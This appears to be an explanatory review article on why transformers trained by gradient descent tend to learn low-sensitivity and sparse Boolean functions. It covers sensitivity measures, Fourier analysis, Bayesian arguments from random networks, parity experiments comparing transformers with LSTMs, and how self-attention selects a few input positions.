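# Simplicity and Low-Sensitivity Biases in Transformers and Language Models

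## Sensitivity, sparsity and other measures of a simple function

The transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many functions usually fit the same examples, so the network's behaviour on new inputs depends on which one it learns. A simplicity bias is a tendency to learn the simpler ones, under a stated measure of simplicity. Much of the research on transformers uses sensitivity as the measure, which is the number of single changes to an input that would change the output. Transformers trained by gradient descent, which reduces the error in many small steps, tend to learn functions with low sensitivity.

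The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an even or an odd number of ones. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the parity of all 40 bits of a string, and also on the parity of only 4 of the 40, without marking which 4 mattered. Transformers learned the 4-bit task and failed on the 40-bit one. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, did the reverse. Both tasks are easy to state and a short program solves either, so explaining why the two networks differ requires a more specific idea of simplicity.

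### The networks

A feedforward network takes an input of fixed size and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, its state, after each token. Here a token is a bit, while in a language model it is a word or part of one. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each update. Parity suits this design because the network needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads a one. Parity over 4 hidden positions needs more states because the network must also track its position in the string.

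A transformer processes all positions in parallel. It turns each token into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the position, and applies a stack of layers. Within a layer, self-attention moves information between positions. For position i it computes a score for every position j,

a(i, j) = (K yⱼ) · (Q yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the current vector at position i, and K and Q are learned matrices. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at position i is the average of the vectors V yⱼ under those weights, V being another learned matrix. A small feedforward network then works on each position separately. Layer normalisation rescales the result: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is zero or a small constant that prevents division by zero.

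Because attention takes an average, a single bit in a long input can easily have little effect. If the weights are equal, flipping one bit of 100 moves the average by a hundredth of the difference between a zero and a one. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites a general form of this result. Without layer normalisation, and with fixed parameters, flipping a bit in a string of length n changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Layer normalisation can undo this shrinkage, since dividing by a very small number magnifies small differences.

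### Counting the flips that matter

A Boolean function f takes a string x of n bits and returns a single bit. Write x⊕i for the string x with its i-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is the number of flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i with f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i).

Average sensitivity is the mean of this over all 2ⁿ strings,

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ s(f, x),

and runs from 0 for a constant function to n. Mathematicians also call it total influence, because it equals the sum, over the n positions, of the chance that flipping that position changes the output. Dividing by n gives the normalised sensitivity, as(f)/n, which is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string changes the output.

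The functions that recur in this research have short formulas:

- Parity is (x₁ + … + xₙ) mod 2. Every flip changes it, so its sensitivity is n at every string.
- Majority is 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ > n/2, and 0 otherwise.
- A k-sparse function, or k-junta, depends on at most k of the n bits, so f(x) = g(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ) for some function g of k bits. Its average sensitivity cannot exceed k, since flipping any other bit does nothing.
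- Sparse parity is parity over k fixed positions. It reaches that ceiling, with sensitivity k at every string.

The 4-bit task has average sensitivity 4 and normalised sensitivity 0.1, while parity over all 40 bits has average sensitivity 40 and normalised sensitivity 1.

There are only eight three-bit strings, so we can compute average sensitivities by hand. Parity has sensitivity 3 at every string, so its average is 3. Majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111, and 2 at each of the other six strings, for an average of 12/8 = 1.5. At 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the output, but flipping the 0 does not. The function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 at every string, so its average is 1. AND, which returns 1 only on 111, has sensitivity 3 there, 1 at each of the three strings with a single 0, and 0 at the other four, for an average of 6/8 = 0.75.

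At this size, majority is as sensitive as a function chosen at random, which changes its output on half of all flips and so averages n/2. As strings get longer, majority's average sensitivity falls further below n/2. The textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) gives the general formulas for parity, majority, the first bit and AND.

| Function | Average sensitivity | n = 3 | n = 100 | Normalised, n = 100 |
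|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Random function | n/2 (expected) | 1.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Majority | about √(2n/π) for large n | 1.5 | about 8 | 0.08 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| AND | n · 2^(1−n) | 0.75 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Majority depends on all 100 of its bits, but its average sensitivity is much closer to that of the first-bit function than to that of parity. Flipping one bit can change the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. About 8% of 100-bit strings have exactly 50 ones, and flipping any of their 50 zeros changes the output. About another 8% have 51 ones, and flipping any of those ones changes it. The remaining 84% have sensitivity 0. An average hides this unevenness. The first-bit function has a lower average sensitivity than majority, but it has no strings of sensitivity 0. For this reason, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026),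 in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use the whole sensitivity profile, which is the number of strings at each level of sensitivity.

### Parities as building blocks

Parity is also the unit from which every other Boolean function can be built. The algebra is easiest if +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, in inputs and outputs alike. The parity of a set S of positions is then simply the product of the bits in S, written x(S). Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way,

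f(x) = Σ c(S) · x(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the n positions. This is the Fourier expansion of f. The numbers c(S) are its Fourier coefficients, and the degree of a term is |S|, the number of bits it multiplies. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so they act as shares of the function, and the share that sits at high degree is a measure of complexity in its own right.

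Average sensitivity is the average degree under those shares:

as(f) = Σ |S| · c(S)².

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of only the terms whose set contains i, and the probability that the flip changes the output equals the sum of those terms' squared coefficients. Summing this probability over all positions counts the squared coefficient of each set S once for every bit in S, which gives the factor |S|.

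Majority on three bits is a quick check. Its expansion is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Each squared coefficient is ¼. The three terms of degree 1 contribute ¾ in total and the single term of degree 3 contributes another ¾, which gives 1.5, matching the count by hand. A bias towards low sensitivity is therefore closely tied to a bias towards low degree. For example, a function with average sensitivity 4 can have at most a fifth of its weight at degree 20 or above.

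### Noise stability and program length

Noise stability is a harsher test than flipping one bit at a time. Every bit flips independently with some probability δ, and noise stability measures how well the outputs before and after agree. In the Fourier expansion, the noise multiplies each term's squared coefficient by (1 − 2δ) once for every bit in the term. With δ = 0.1, the first-bit function keeps its output 90% of the time, majority on long strings about 80%, and parity over 4 bits about 70%. Parity over 40 bits is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the 50% expected by chance.

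Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, prefer this measure for language models, partly because average sensitivity does not extend naturally from bits to real-valued inputs. They also object that average sensitivity predicts too little. A theorem by Ehud Friedgut guarantees that a function with low average sensitivity agrees on most inputs with some k-sparse function, but the bound on k grows exponentially with the sensitivity. In three language models that Haris and colleagues examined, influence was far more concentrated than the theorem requires, with 5 to 10 of 256 tokens each carrying at least a tenth of the total. The objection has less force for strings of bits, which most of the controlled experiments use.

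The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. For a Boolean function, the object can be its truth table, the list of its 2ⁿ outputs in a fixed order. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers approximate it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) does this by compressing the truth table with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads the string. Functions that need fewer dictionary entries count as simpler.

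Bhattamishra and colleagues state that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse can fail. Parity is the clearest counterexample to the converse, since a one-line program computes it but it has the highest possible sensitivity. The first claim needs some care, and the version that Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* is for maximum sensitivity, the largest sensitivity at any string. If no string has sensitivity above s, at most s of a string's neighbours have a different output from it, so the majority output among any 2s + 1 neighbours is the string's own. Given the outputs on all strings within 2s flips of some centre, one can therefore work outwards and fill in the entire table. For 40-bit strings and s = 4, about 100 million bits determine a table of roughly 1.1 trillion bits.

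Low average sensitivity does not guarantee that a function is simple. For example, a function that is 1 on a random fortieth of all 40-bit strings and 0 on the rest has an average sensitivity just under 2, but describing it exactly takes about 185 billion bits because the 1s follow no pattern. Friedgut's theorem shows that a function with low average sensitivity does have a simple approximation.

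### Expressing, sampling and training

"Transformers are bad at parity" can mean that no parameter setting computes it, that random settings rarely do, or that training does not find a setting that does. These claims need different evidence, and only some of them are true of transformers.

Expressivity concerns which functions some setting of the parameters can compute. A large enough feedforward network can compute any Boolean function, though the obvious construction grows exponentially with n. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. They showed that a one-layer transformer can only compute functions whose average sensitivity grows at most roughly as √n (up to powers of log n), while parity's grows as n. Majority's average sensitivity is at this limit, and a single layer can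 compute it by averaging the bits evenly and comparing the result with one half. Earlier two-layer constructions for parity relied on unusual features, such as position vectors that depend on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that computes parity without such features or layer normalisation. Transformers can therefore compute parity, so limited expressivity does not explain why they fail to learn it in training.

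An untrained network with randomly drawn parameters still computes some function, and some functions turn up far more often than others. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 100 million random feedforward networks with 7 input bits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ Boolean functions on 7 bits, and the chance of drawing a given one fell roughly exponentially with its Lempel–Ziv complexity. How often a function turns up also depends on the architecture. On 5 bits, a uniformly random function is parity less than once in two billion draws. Bhattamishra and colleagues found parity about once in every 30,000 random LSTMs, but not once in 10 million random transformers. Sensitivity fits this gap between architectures better than program length, which cannot account for it because parity's program is equally short in both cases.

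Learnability concerns what training finds from a limited set of examples. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training examples, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The trained networks did well when the target function was simple. They did worse on simple targets when the starting weights came from a much wider distribution, which weakens the preference for simple functions in random networks. Trained networks also arrived at functions of each complexity about as often as expected from random networks that fit the training data. This is the best reason to treat random networks as a guide to trained ones.

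It is an imperfect guide, however. Mingard and colleagues' evidence comes from small feedforward networks. Random LSTMs with the usual starting weights also have low sensitivity, yet LSTMs easily learn 40-bit parity. On the 4-bit task, LSTMs fit every training example but score close to 50% on new strings, so the problem is which of the fitting functions they learn. Hahn and Rofin explain transformers' difficulty with full parity by sharpness, meaning that a slight change to the parameters that compute parity on long strings destroys the solution.

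## Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same Boolean functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs before training and while the networks fitted random labels. If transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, they should show it even when no target function requires it. They do, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the weights are chosen, and the effect is less closely related to the parity results than it first appears.

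### Networks with random weights

The transformers in this study are encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. The researchers added a token to each string and read the network's answer from the output vector at that token. They estimated a network's sensitivity by flipping bits in 10,000 random strings, usually 20 bits long, and repeated this for 75 to 1,000 networks of each size and type.

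They drew the weights in four ways. A uniform distribution between −10 and 10 and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 both give large weights. The other two are the uniform and normal forms of Xavier initialisation, a common method that gives wider networks smaller starting weights. In the normal form, the standard deviation is 1/√d for a network of width d. At width 256 that is 0.0625, or 1/160 of the other Gaussian's.

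With large weights, random transformers mostly had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher values, though still below 0.5, the normalised sensitivity expected of a function chosen at random. Adding layers made sensitive functions more likely in both architectures, but even 12-layer transformers were far more biased towards low sensitivity than single-layer recurrent networks. The transformers' normalised sensitivity fell as strings got longer, while that of LSTMs stayed high up to 200 bits. With Xavier weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and that of transformers was only somewhat lower. The random LSTMs that computed parity also had uniformly drawn weights.

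Bhattamishra and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that attention in their random transformers behaved almost as if each position attended to just one other position. Theorists had already shown that such "hard-attention" transformers can compute only functions that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates can compute, and these functions have low average sensitivity. Large weights probably encourage this behaviour by pushing the attention scores far apart, so that the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the position with the highest score.

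Part of the effect may come from a bias towards functions that return mostly ones or mostly zeros, which *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows in random feedforward networks. Such functions cannot be very sensitive. For example, one that returns 1 on 1% of strings has a normalised sensitivity of at most 0.02. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) traced the bias towards simple functions to particular components, including layer normalisation and the residual connections that add a layer's input to its output. Transformers get the bias from these components, while networks built from other components can be biased towards complex functions.

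### The argument from random networks to trained ones

The argument for treating random networks as a guide to trained ones is Bayesian. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. This is the prior. Now draw many random networks and discard every one that gets any example in the training set S wrong. Among those that remain, the probability of f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise,

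where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits all of S. The training data rule functions out, but they do not change the relative odds of the functions that survive. If one fitting function is a thousand times more common than another among random networks, it is still a thousand times more common after the discarding. Since random transformers mostly compute insensitive functions, the ones that fit the data should be about as insensitive as the data allow.

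The argument applies to trained networks only if training finds each function about as often as this filtered random search would. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* informally assumes that this holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the form of gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption. In their main experiment, they trained a feedforward network a million times, from different starting weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images, and they recorded the answers on 100 test images. Of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, a few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks. The same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under random search, which the researchers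 estimated with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random search.

The agreement also held for convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and for an LSTM that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues did not test transformers, so Bhattamishra and colleagues had to assume that the result carries over to them, and wrote only that training "could be" biased in the same way.

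Later work makes this step look weaker. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, ran a random search on a task small enough to allow it, with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and random search reached 82.8%, which seems to support the argument. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but random search did not improve, because rescaling a layer's weights in these networks does not change their classifications. SGD therefore adds its own bias when it starts from sensible weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the strict claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, as "likely false for real-world neural networks".

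In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that a feedforward network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data will generalise well if a much smaller network can compute the target function. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n for n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong. The proof does not establish how closely real training resembles a random choice among fitting networks.

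A further problem is that the effect of the starting weights can depend on the optimiser. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. Under SGD with a low learning rate, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% to 58.6% as the starting weights grew, although every setting fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Under Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, so the contrast between random networks with very large weights may have little effect on the trained networks, though a bias that comes from the architecture itself could survive. Kövér and colleagues have since proved that random transformers have a low-sensitivity bias and observed that it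 persists after training.

Starting weights can also account for much of the apparent difference between architectures. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical rules about objects described by four bits. From random starting weights and ten examples, LSTMs reached 85.9% accuracy and transformers 80.4%. After the researchers optimised the starting weights on many related tasks, the scores rose to 94.7% and 93.8%, narrowing the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9.

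Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that trained transformers and LSTMs both learn full parity and sparse parity on 20-bit strings, the length at which they mostly measured random networks. Parity is extremely rare among random transformers even at 5 bits, but trained transformers still learn it at 20, which counts against a simple reading of the argument.

### Fitting random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of trained networks directly. They made 20 datasets, each with 1,000 random 40-bit strings, and gave each string one of two labels at random with equal probability. They trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of parameters, 100 runs of each, starting from Xavier-initialized weights and continuing until the networks fitted every label. They estimated sensitivity after each pass through the data.

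No pattern connects the labels, so no string outside the training set has a correct answer. The training set covers only about a billionth of all 40-bit strings, so functions of almost any average sensitivity can fit it. A trained network's sensitivity therefore reflects how it labels the remaining strings.

Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, so the networks learned insensitive functions first and more sensitive ones as they fitted more labels. Transformers finished with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs. A comparison of fully trained networks on 15 datasets, with 100 models per dataset, gave the same result. Xavier initialization gives both architectures low sensitivity, so much of the final gap must arise during training. These results are better evidence for a low-sensitivity bias in trained transformers than any measurement on random weights.

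### Functions with a correct answer

The remaining experiments tested whether the bias helps when the target function is itself insensitive. For the two parity tasks, the researchers trained on 30,000 strings and tested on 10,000 others. They tuned depth, width and learning rate for both architectures and kept the best result. They spent about 400 hours of GPU time searching for settings that would let the LSTMs learn 4-bit parity, so the LSTMs had a fair chance. Both architectures needed Adam, since neither learned the parity tasks with plain SGD.

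They also trained on majority over 5 hidden positions, on random functions of 5 hidden positions, and on "dictator" functions, which copy one bit. In many runs they flipped some of the training labels but left the strings and the test labels unchanged.

| Target function | String length | Wrong training labels | Transformers, new strings | LSTMs, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 40 | none | fail | generalise well |
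| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | none | generalise well | about 50% |
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | 5–20% | 100% | about 50% |
| Majority of 5 bits | 50–200 | 10–30% | near 100% | below 75% on longer strings |
| Dictator (1 bit) | 100–700 | 10–30% | near 100% | below 75% on longer strings |
| Random function of 5 bits | 50 | 10% | 100% on all 10 datasets | mostly below 75% |

As on 4-bit parity, LSTMs fitted all the training data in the other sparse tasks. They also ended with much higher sensitivity than the target function, while the transformers' sensitivity matched the target's. On sparse parity, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights or randomly switches off parts of the network, made LSTMs take longer to overfit but did not help them generalise. With even more regularisation, they could not fit the training set.

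Transformers fail differently on full parity, where they struggle to fit even the training strings. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found the same for small transformers and concluded that the obstacle is optimisation. This is surprising because transformers can memorise 1,000 strings whose labels follow no rule.

Bhattamishra and colleagues combined both kinds of parity in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits each. If the first bit was 1, the label was the parity of all the bits, and if it was 0, the label was the parity of 4 of them. Half of the examples followed each rule. LSTMs fitted all the training data, then scored near 100% on new full-parity strings and 50% on new sparse ones. Transformers scored near 100% on new sparse strings and 50% on new full-parity ones. Their training accuracy settled at around 75%, which is what a network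 would get by learning half the data and guessing on the other half.

When 10% of the training labels were flipped, the transformers' training accuracy on sparse parity levelled off at 90%, as expected if they had learned the true function without fitting the wrong labels. In some runs, they fitted the wrong labels too after much longer training, so when training stops can matter. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones. With clean labels, they generalised in some cases on random functions of 5 bits when the strings were shorter than 150 bits, but flipping 10% of the labels sharply reduced their accuracy.

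With clean data, the gap between the architectures is narrower than the table suggests. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained both on majority over 5 of 20 bits, 5 of 40 bits and 3 of 50 bits. Given 2,000 clean examples, both learned all three reliably. They also performed comparably on parity over 4 of 20 bits, though many individual runs failed. LSTMs fall behind on long strings, wrong labels and sparse parity beyond 20 bits. Peters and colleagues also corrupted the input strings instead of the labels, a different problem that transformers often fail.

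### Why low sensitivity does not explain sparse parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that transformers' bias toward insensitive functions does not directly explain why they learn sparse parity, though the two findings may be related. They expected transformers to find the relevant bits through a mechanism like one known from feedforward networks, but they left the details open.

A short calculation supports their caution. A lookup table that returns 1 on the roughly 15,000 training strings labelled 1, and 0 on every other string, fits all 30,000 examples of 4-bit parity. Its average sensitivity is about one millionth, because the ones are scattered among 1.1 trillion strings, while the correct function has an average sensitivity of 4. A learner that only minimised average sensitivity would therefore pick the lookup table and fail on new strings. Minimising average sensitivity would also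 do little to stop a learner from fitting wrong labels, since adding 3,000 isolated exceptions to a sparse parity changes its average sensitivity by less than a millionth. Something other than average sensitivity must keep transformers from memorising.

Transformers memorise when trained on too little data. They learned 4-bit parity on 40-bit strings from as few as 2,500 examples, in fewer than 10,000 training steps, but with 1,000 examples every run overfitted. Even 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the right positions, because there are only 91,390 ways to choose 4 positions out of 40, and each wrong choice matches the label of a random example half the time. With 5,000 to 10,000 examples, some of the deeper transformers also overfitted where shallower ones succeeded.

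The researchers verified that transformers could learn every function of 3 bits in 50-bit strings with 10% of the labels wrong, but they could not get good results on 100-bit strings with 5 relevant bits. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 positions out of 100, more than 800 times as many as in the 40-bit task. Yet the normalised sensitivity of 5-bit parity on 100-bit strings is only 0.05, half that of the 40-bit task, which transformers learn. Known results on gradient-based learning fit this pattern better than sensitivity does, because they show that the number of steps needed to learn sparse parity grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the string length and k is the number of relevant bits.

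Accuracy on sparse parity also tends to improve suddenly, often staying flat for thousands of steps and then jumping to nearly 100%. On small datasets, or with fixed position vectors, training accuracy can climb well before accuracy on new strings starts to rise, a delay known as grokking. LSTMs make a similar jump on full parity, so sudden progress is not limited to transformers or to low-sensitivity functions.

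Bhattamishra and colleagues also do not know why LSTMs overfit. Position vectors are unlikely to be the reason, since LSTMs with learned position vectors failed in the same way and transformers succeeded with either fixed or learned ones. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* that recurrent networks can need far more examples than transformers when each prompt specifies which positions matter. However, the relevant positions never change in the Boolean tasks, and recurrent networks can lose most of that disadvantage in a simplified version of the paper's model.

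### Strings of varying length and film reviews

Each task so far used strings of a fixed length. Bhattamishra and colleagues also built variable-length versions of sparse parity and sparse majority by scattering a filler symbol, 2, among the bits. The label is the value of the ordinary function after the fillers are removed. For example, 12002212 becomes 1001, and if positions 1 and 3 are relevant, the sparse parity label is the parity of 1 and 0.

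These functions still depend on only a few bits, so the hypothesis predicts an advantage for transformers, but there was almost none. With 5 relevant bits, both architectures generalised up to a length of about 40 for parity and 100 for majority, and neither did well on longer inputs. Transformers did better only when the lengths hardly varied. The fillers probably removed the advantage by moving the relevant bits around, so that a network could no longer learn to attend to the same few positions in every string. If so, the advantage on fixed-length tasks depends considerably on fixed positions, and low sensitivity alone is not enough to produce it.

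The other negative result comes from real text. The researchers trained both architectures to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using two datasets: SST, with about 67,000 short training examples, and IMDB, with whole reviews. Words have no bits to flip, so the researchers replaced each word in turn with random words from the vocabulary and counted how often the predicted label changed. They also measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, and on SST they repeated the test with random noise added to the word vectors.

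As with Boolean functions, sensitivity rose during training in both architectures. Transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs, even though a low-sensitivity bias should suit reviews, whose sentiment often depends on just a few words. Among models trained on SST, those more sensitive to word replacement tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, had lower sensitivity and higher test accuracy than either architecture trained from scratch. This difference could come from the architecture, the extra training, or both, but the transformers trained from scratch showed no such advantage over LSTMs.

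## How self-attention learns functions of a few inputs

A lookup table can have lower average sensitivity than 4-bit parity, so low sensitivity alone cannot explain why transformers learn the parity. The way attention works offers a more direct explanation. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel et al., 2022) proved that a single attention head can pick a few positions out of a long input, and that a layer built this way needs few examples to generalise. The head creates a new variable that depends only on those positions, which the paper calls "sparse variable creation", and a feedforward network computes the answer from that variable.

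### How one head selects positions

Suppose that k of the n bits matter. As in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, the network's answer comes from the output at an extra token. Each position has its own vector, and these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The selection takes four steps:

1. The matrices Q and K make the extra token's query point towards the sum of the k relevant position vectors. Each relevant position then gets a high score, β, and every other position gets a score near 0.
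2. The softmax turns the scores into weights. Each relevant position gets e^β / (k·e^β + n − k), which is close to 1/k when β is large enough.
3. The matrix V reads off the bit at each position, so the head's output is roughly the fraction of relevant bits that are ones.
4. The feedforward network converts this fraction into the answer.

With 3 relevant bits out of 300, a score of 9.2 leaves only 1% of the attention for the other 297 positions. The fraction of attention on 1s is then close to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To compute parity, the feedforward network returns 0, 1, 0 and 1 for these values, and to compute AND it returns 1 only for the last. The required score grows slowly with string length. Keeping the irrelevant positions' share at 1% requires a score of 10.5 for 1,100 positions and 17.3 for a million. If the score stayed at 9.2, irrelevant positions would receive 97% of the attention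 at a million positions, so a network with weights of fixed size cannot select positions this way in arbitrarily long strings.

Parity, AND and majority depend only on how many of the relevant bits are ones, so the fraction is all the network needs to compute them. Other functions also depend on which of the relevant bits are ones. To distinguish the eight possible patterns of three bits, the head could weight their positions in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each pattern a different total. Edelman and colleagues showed that a transformer layer can represent any function of k bits exactly, with weights whose size grows at most exponentially in k. When only the number of ones matters, the size grows as a power of k.

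### Why the number of examples grows as log n

Let m be the number of training examples and C a limit on the size of the attention and feedforward weights. Edelman and colleagues proved that, with 99% probability, the gap between a layer's error on the training set and its error on new inputs is at most about

√(poly(C) · log n / m),

where poly(C) is a fixed power of C and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. To keep the gap below ε, it is enough to have about poly(C) · log n / ε² examples. Because the scores must themselves rise with log n, the full dependence on length is a power of log n, which is still far below n.

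The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list, called a cover. For every network within the weight limit, the list must contain one whose outputs are within ε of that network's on all the training inputs. The chance that any one network does well on the training set but badly elsewhere falls exponentially with the number of training examples, m. With N networks on the list, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times as large, so m has to grow only with log N.

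Two properties of attention keep the list short. First, a position's score is a linear function of the vector at that position, and m strings of length n contain mn such vectors. By standard results on linear functions with bounded weights, a list whose log-size grows only as log(mn)/ε² is enough to approximate all mn scores to within ε. Second, the softmax keeps small errors from adding up. If no score changes by more than ε, the attention weights change by at most 2ε in total, however many positions there are. In a plain sum over n positions, errors of ε could add up to nε.

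The number of labeled examples any learner needs grows at least logarithmically with the input length n. To learn which 3 positions matter, the learner must distinguish all possible sets of 3, and each label provides at most one bit of information. The table compares this minimum with a requirement that starts at the same value but grows in proportion to n.

| String length | Possible sets of 3 positions | Minimum number of examples | Growth in proportion to length |
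|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 161,700 | 18 | 18 |
| 300 | about 4.5 million | 23 | 54 |
| 1,100 | about 221 million | 28 | 198 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 58 | 180,000 |

Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction by training a transformer layer to compute the AND of 3 hidden bits in random strings. They measured how large the training set had to be to avoid overfitting as the strings got longer. The results were consistent with this size growing logarithmically with the string length n.

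### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers every network with small enough weights, regardless of how anyone found the network. It does not show that training will find a network that fits the data, or that the weights will stay small during training.

The bound also does not show that functions of many inputs are hard. Full parity depends only on the number of ones, so a network can represent it with weights whose size is a power of n. By the same bound, any network with weights of that size will generalise if it fits enough examples, and the number needed is also only a power of n. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers struggled even to fit the training strings for 40-bit parity, which is a difficulty with training that the bound does not cover.

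Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, partly close this gap. They replace gradient descent with an idealised learner biased towards small weights and low sharpness. They construct a transformer that computes the target function, and assume that the trained network has smaller weights and lower sharpness than this construction. In their experiments, the trained networks' weights and sharpness were both lower by a factor of roughly 100. The main sharpness term in their bound grows as ωD³, where D is the degree of the target function and ω is the number of parities in its Fourier expansion. Functions built from a few low-degree parities therefore get the best guarantees.

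These guarantees are still loose. For a function made of ten 2-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the fully proved bound becomes informative only at about 2 billion examples, far more than the roughly one million possible strings. When Lintilhac and Shaikh measure one term on their construction instead of bounding it mathematically, 8,192 examples are enough to make the bound informative.

### Few examples but many steps

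AND is easy to learn because each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own. If ones and zeros are equally common, the AND of 3 bits is 1 in a quarter of the strings where a given relevant bit is 1, and in none of the strings where that bit is 0. A learner can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time. In a 3-bit parity, knowing the values of one or even two relevant bits does not help predict the label.

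Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on the parity of 3 hidden bits. The networks learned it, but the loss stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell abruptly. The capacity bound cannot explain this because it does not describe how training proceeds.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem. With bits written as +1 and −1, the average of x(S)·x(S′) over all strings is 0 unless S and S′ are the same set. A guess that gets 4 of 5 positions right therefore matches the labels no better than one that gets none right. This is a severe problem for any method that learns only from averages over many examples, including gradient descent, because a gradient is an average. In the statistical query model, the standard model of these methods, finding a k-bit parity takes on the order of n^k queries when the averages are noisy,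 even though only about k log n examples are needed to identify the positions.

Identifying 5 relevant bits out of 1,000 takes about 43 bits of information, but there are more than 8 trillion possible sets of positions. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination can avoid searching through these sets, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and the method solves the system quickly. Even a small amount of label noise makes this method fail, and researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

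Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits in strings of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits. With at least one learning rate, each kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers were less robust than most of the others. They needed batches of at least 16 examples, and Barak and colleagues trained them with Adam. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the theoretical limit. The exponent was larger on longer strings, so these results do not guarantee similar success at larger n.

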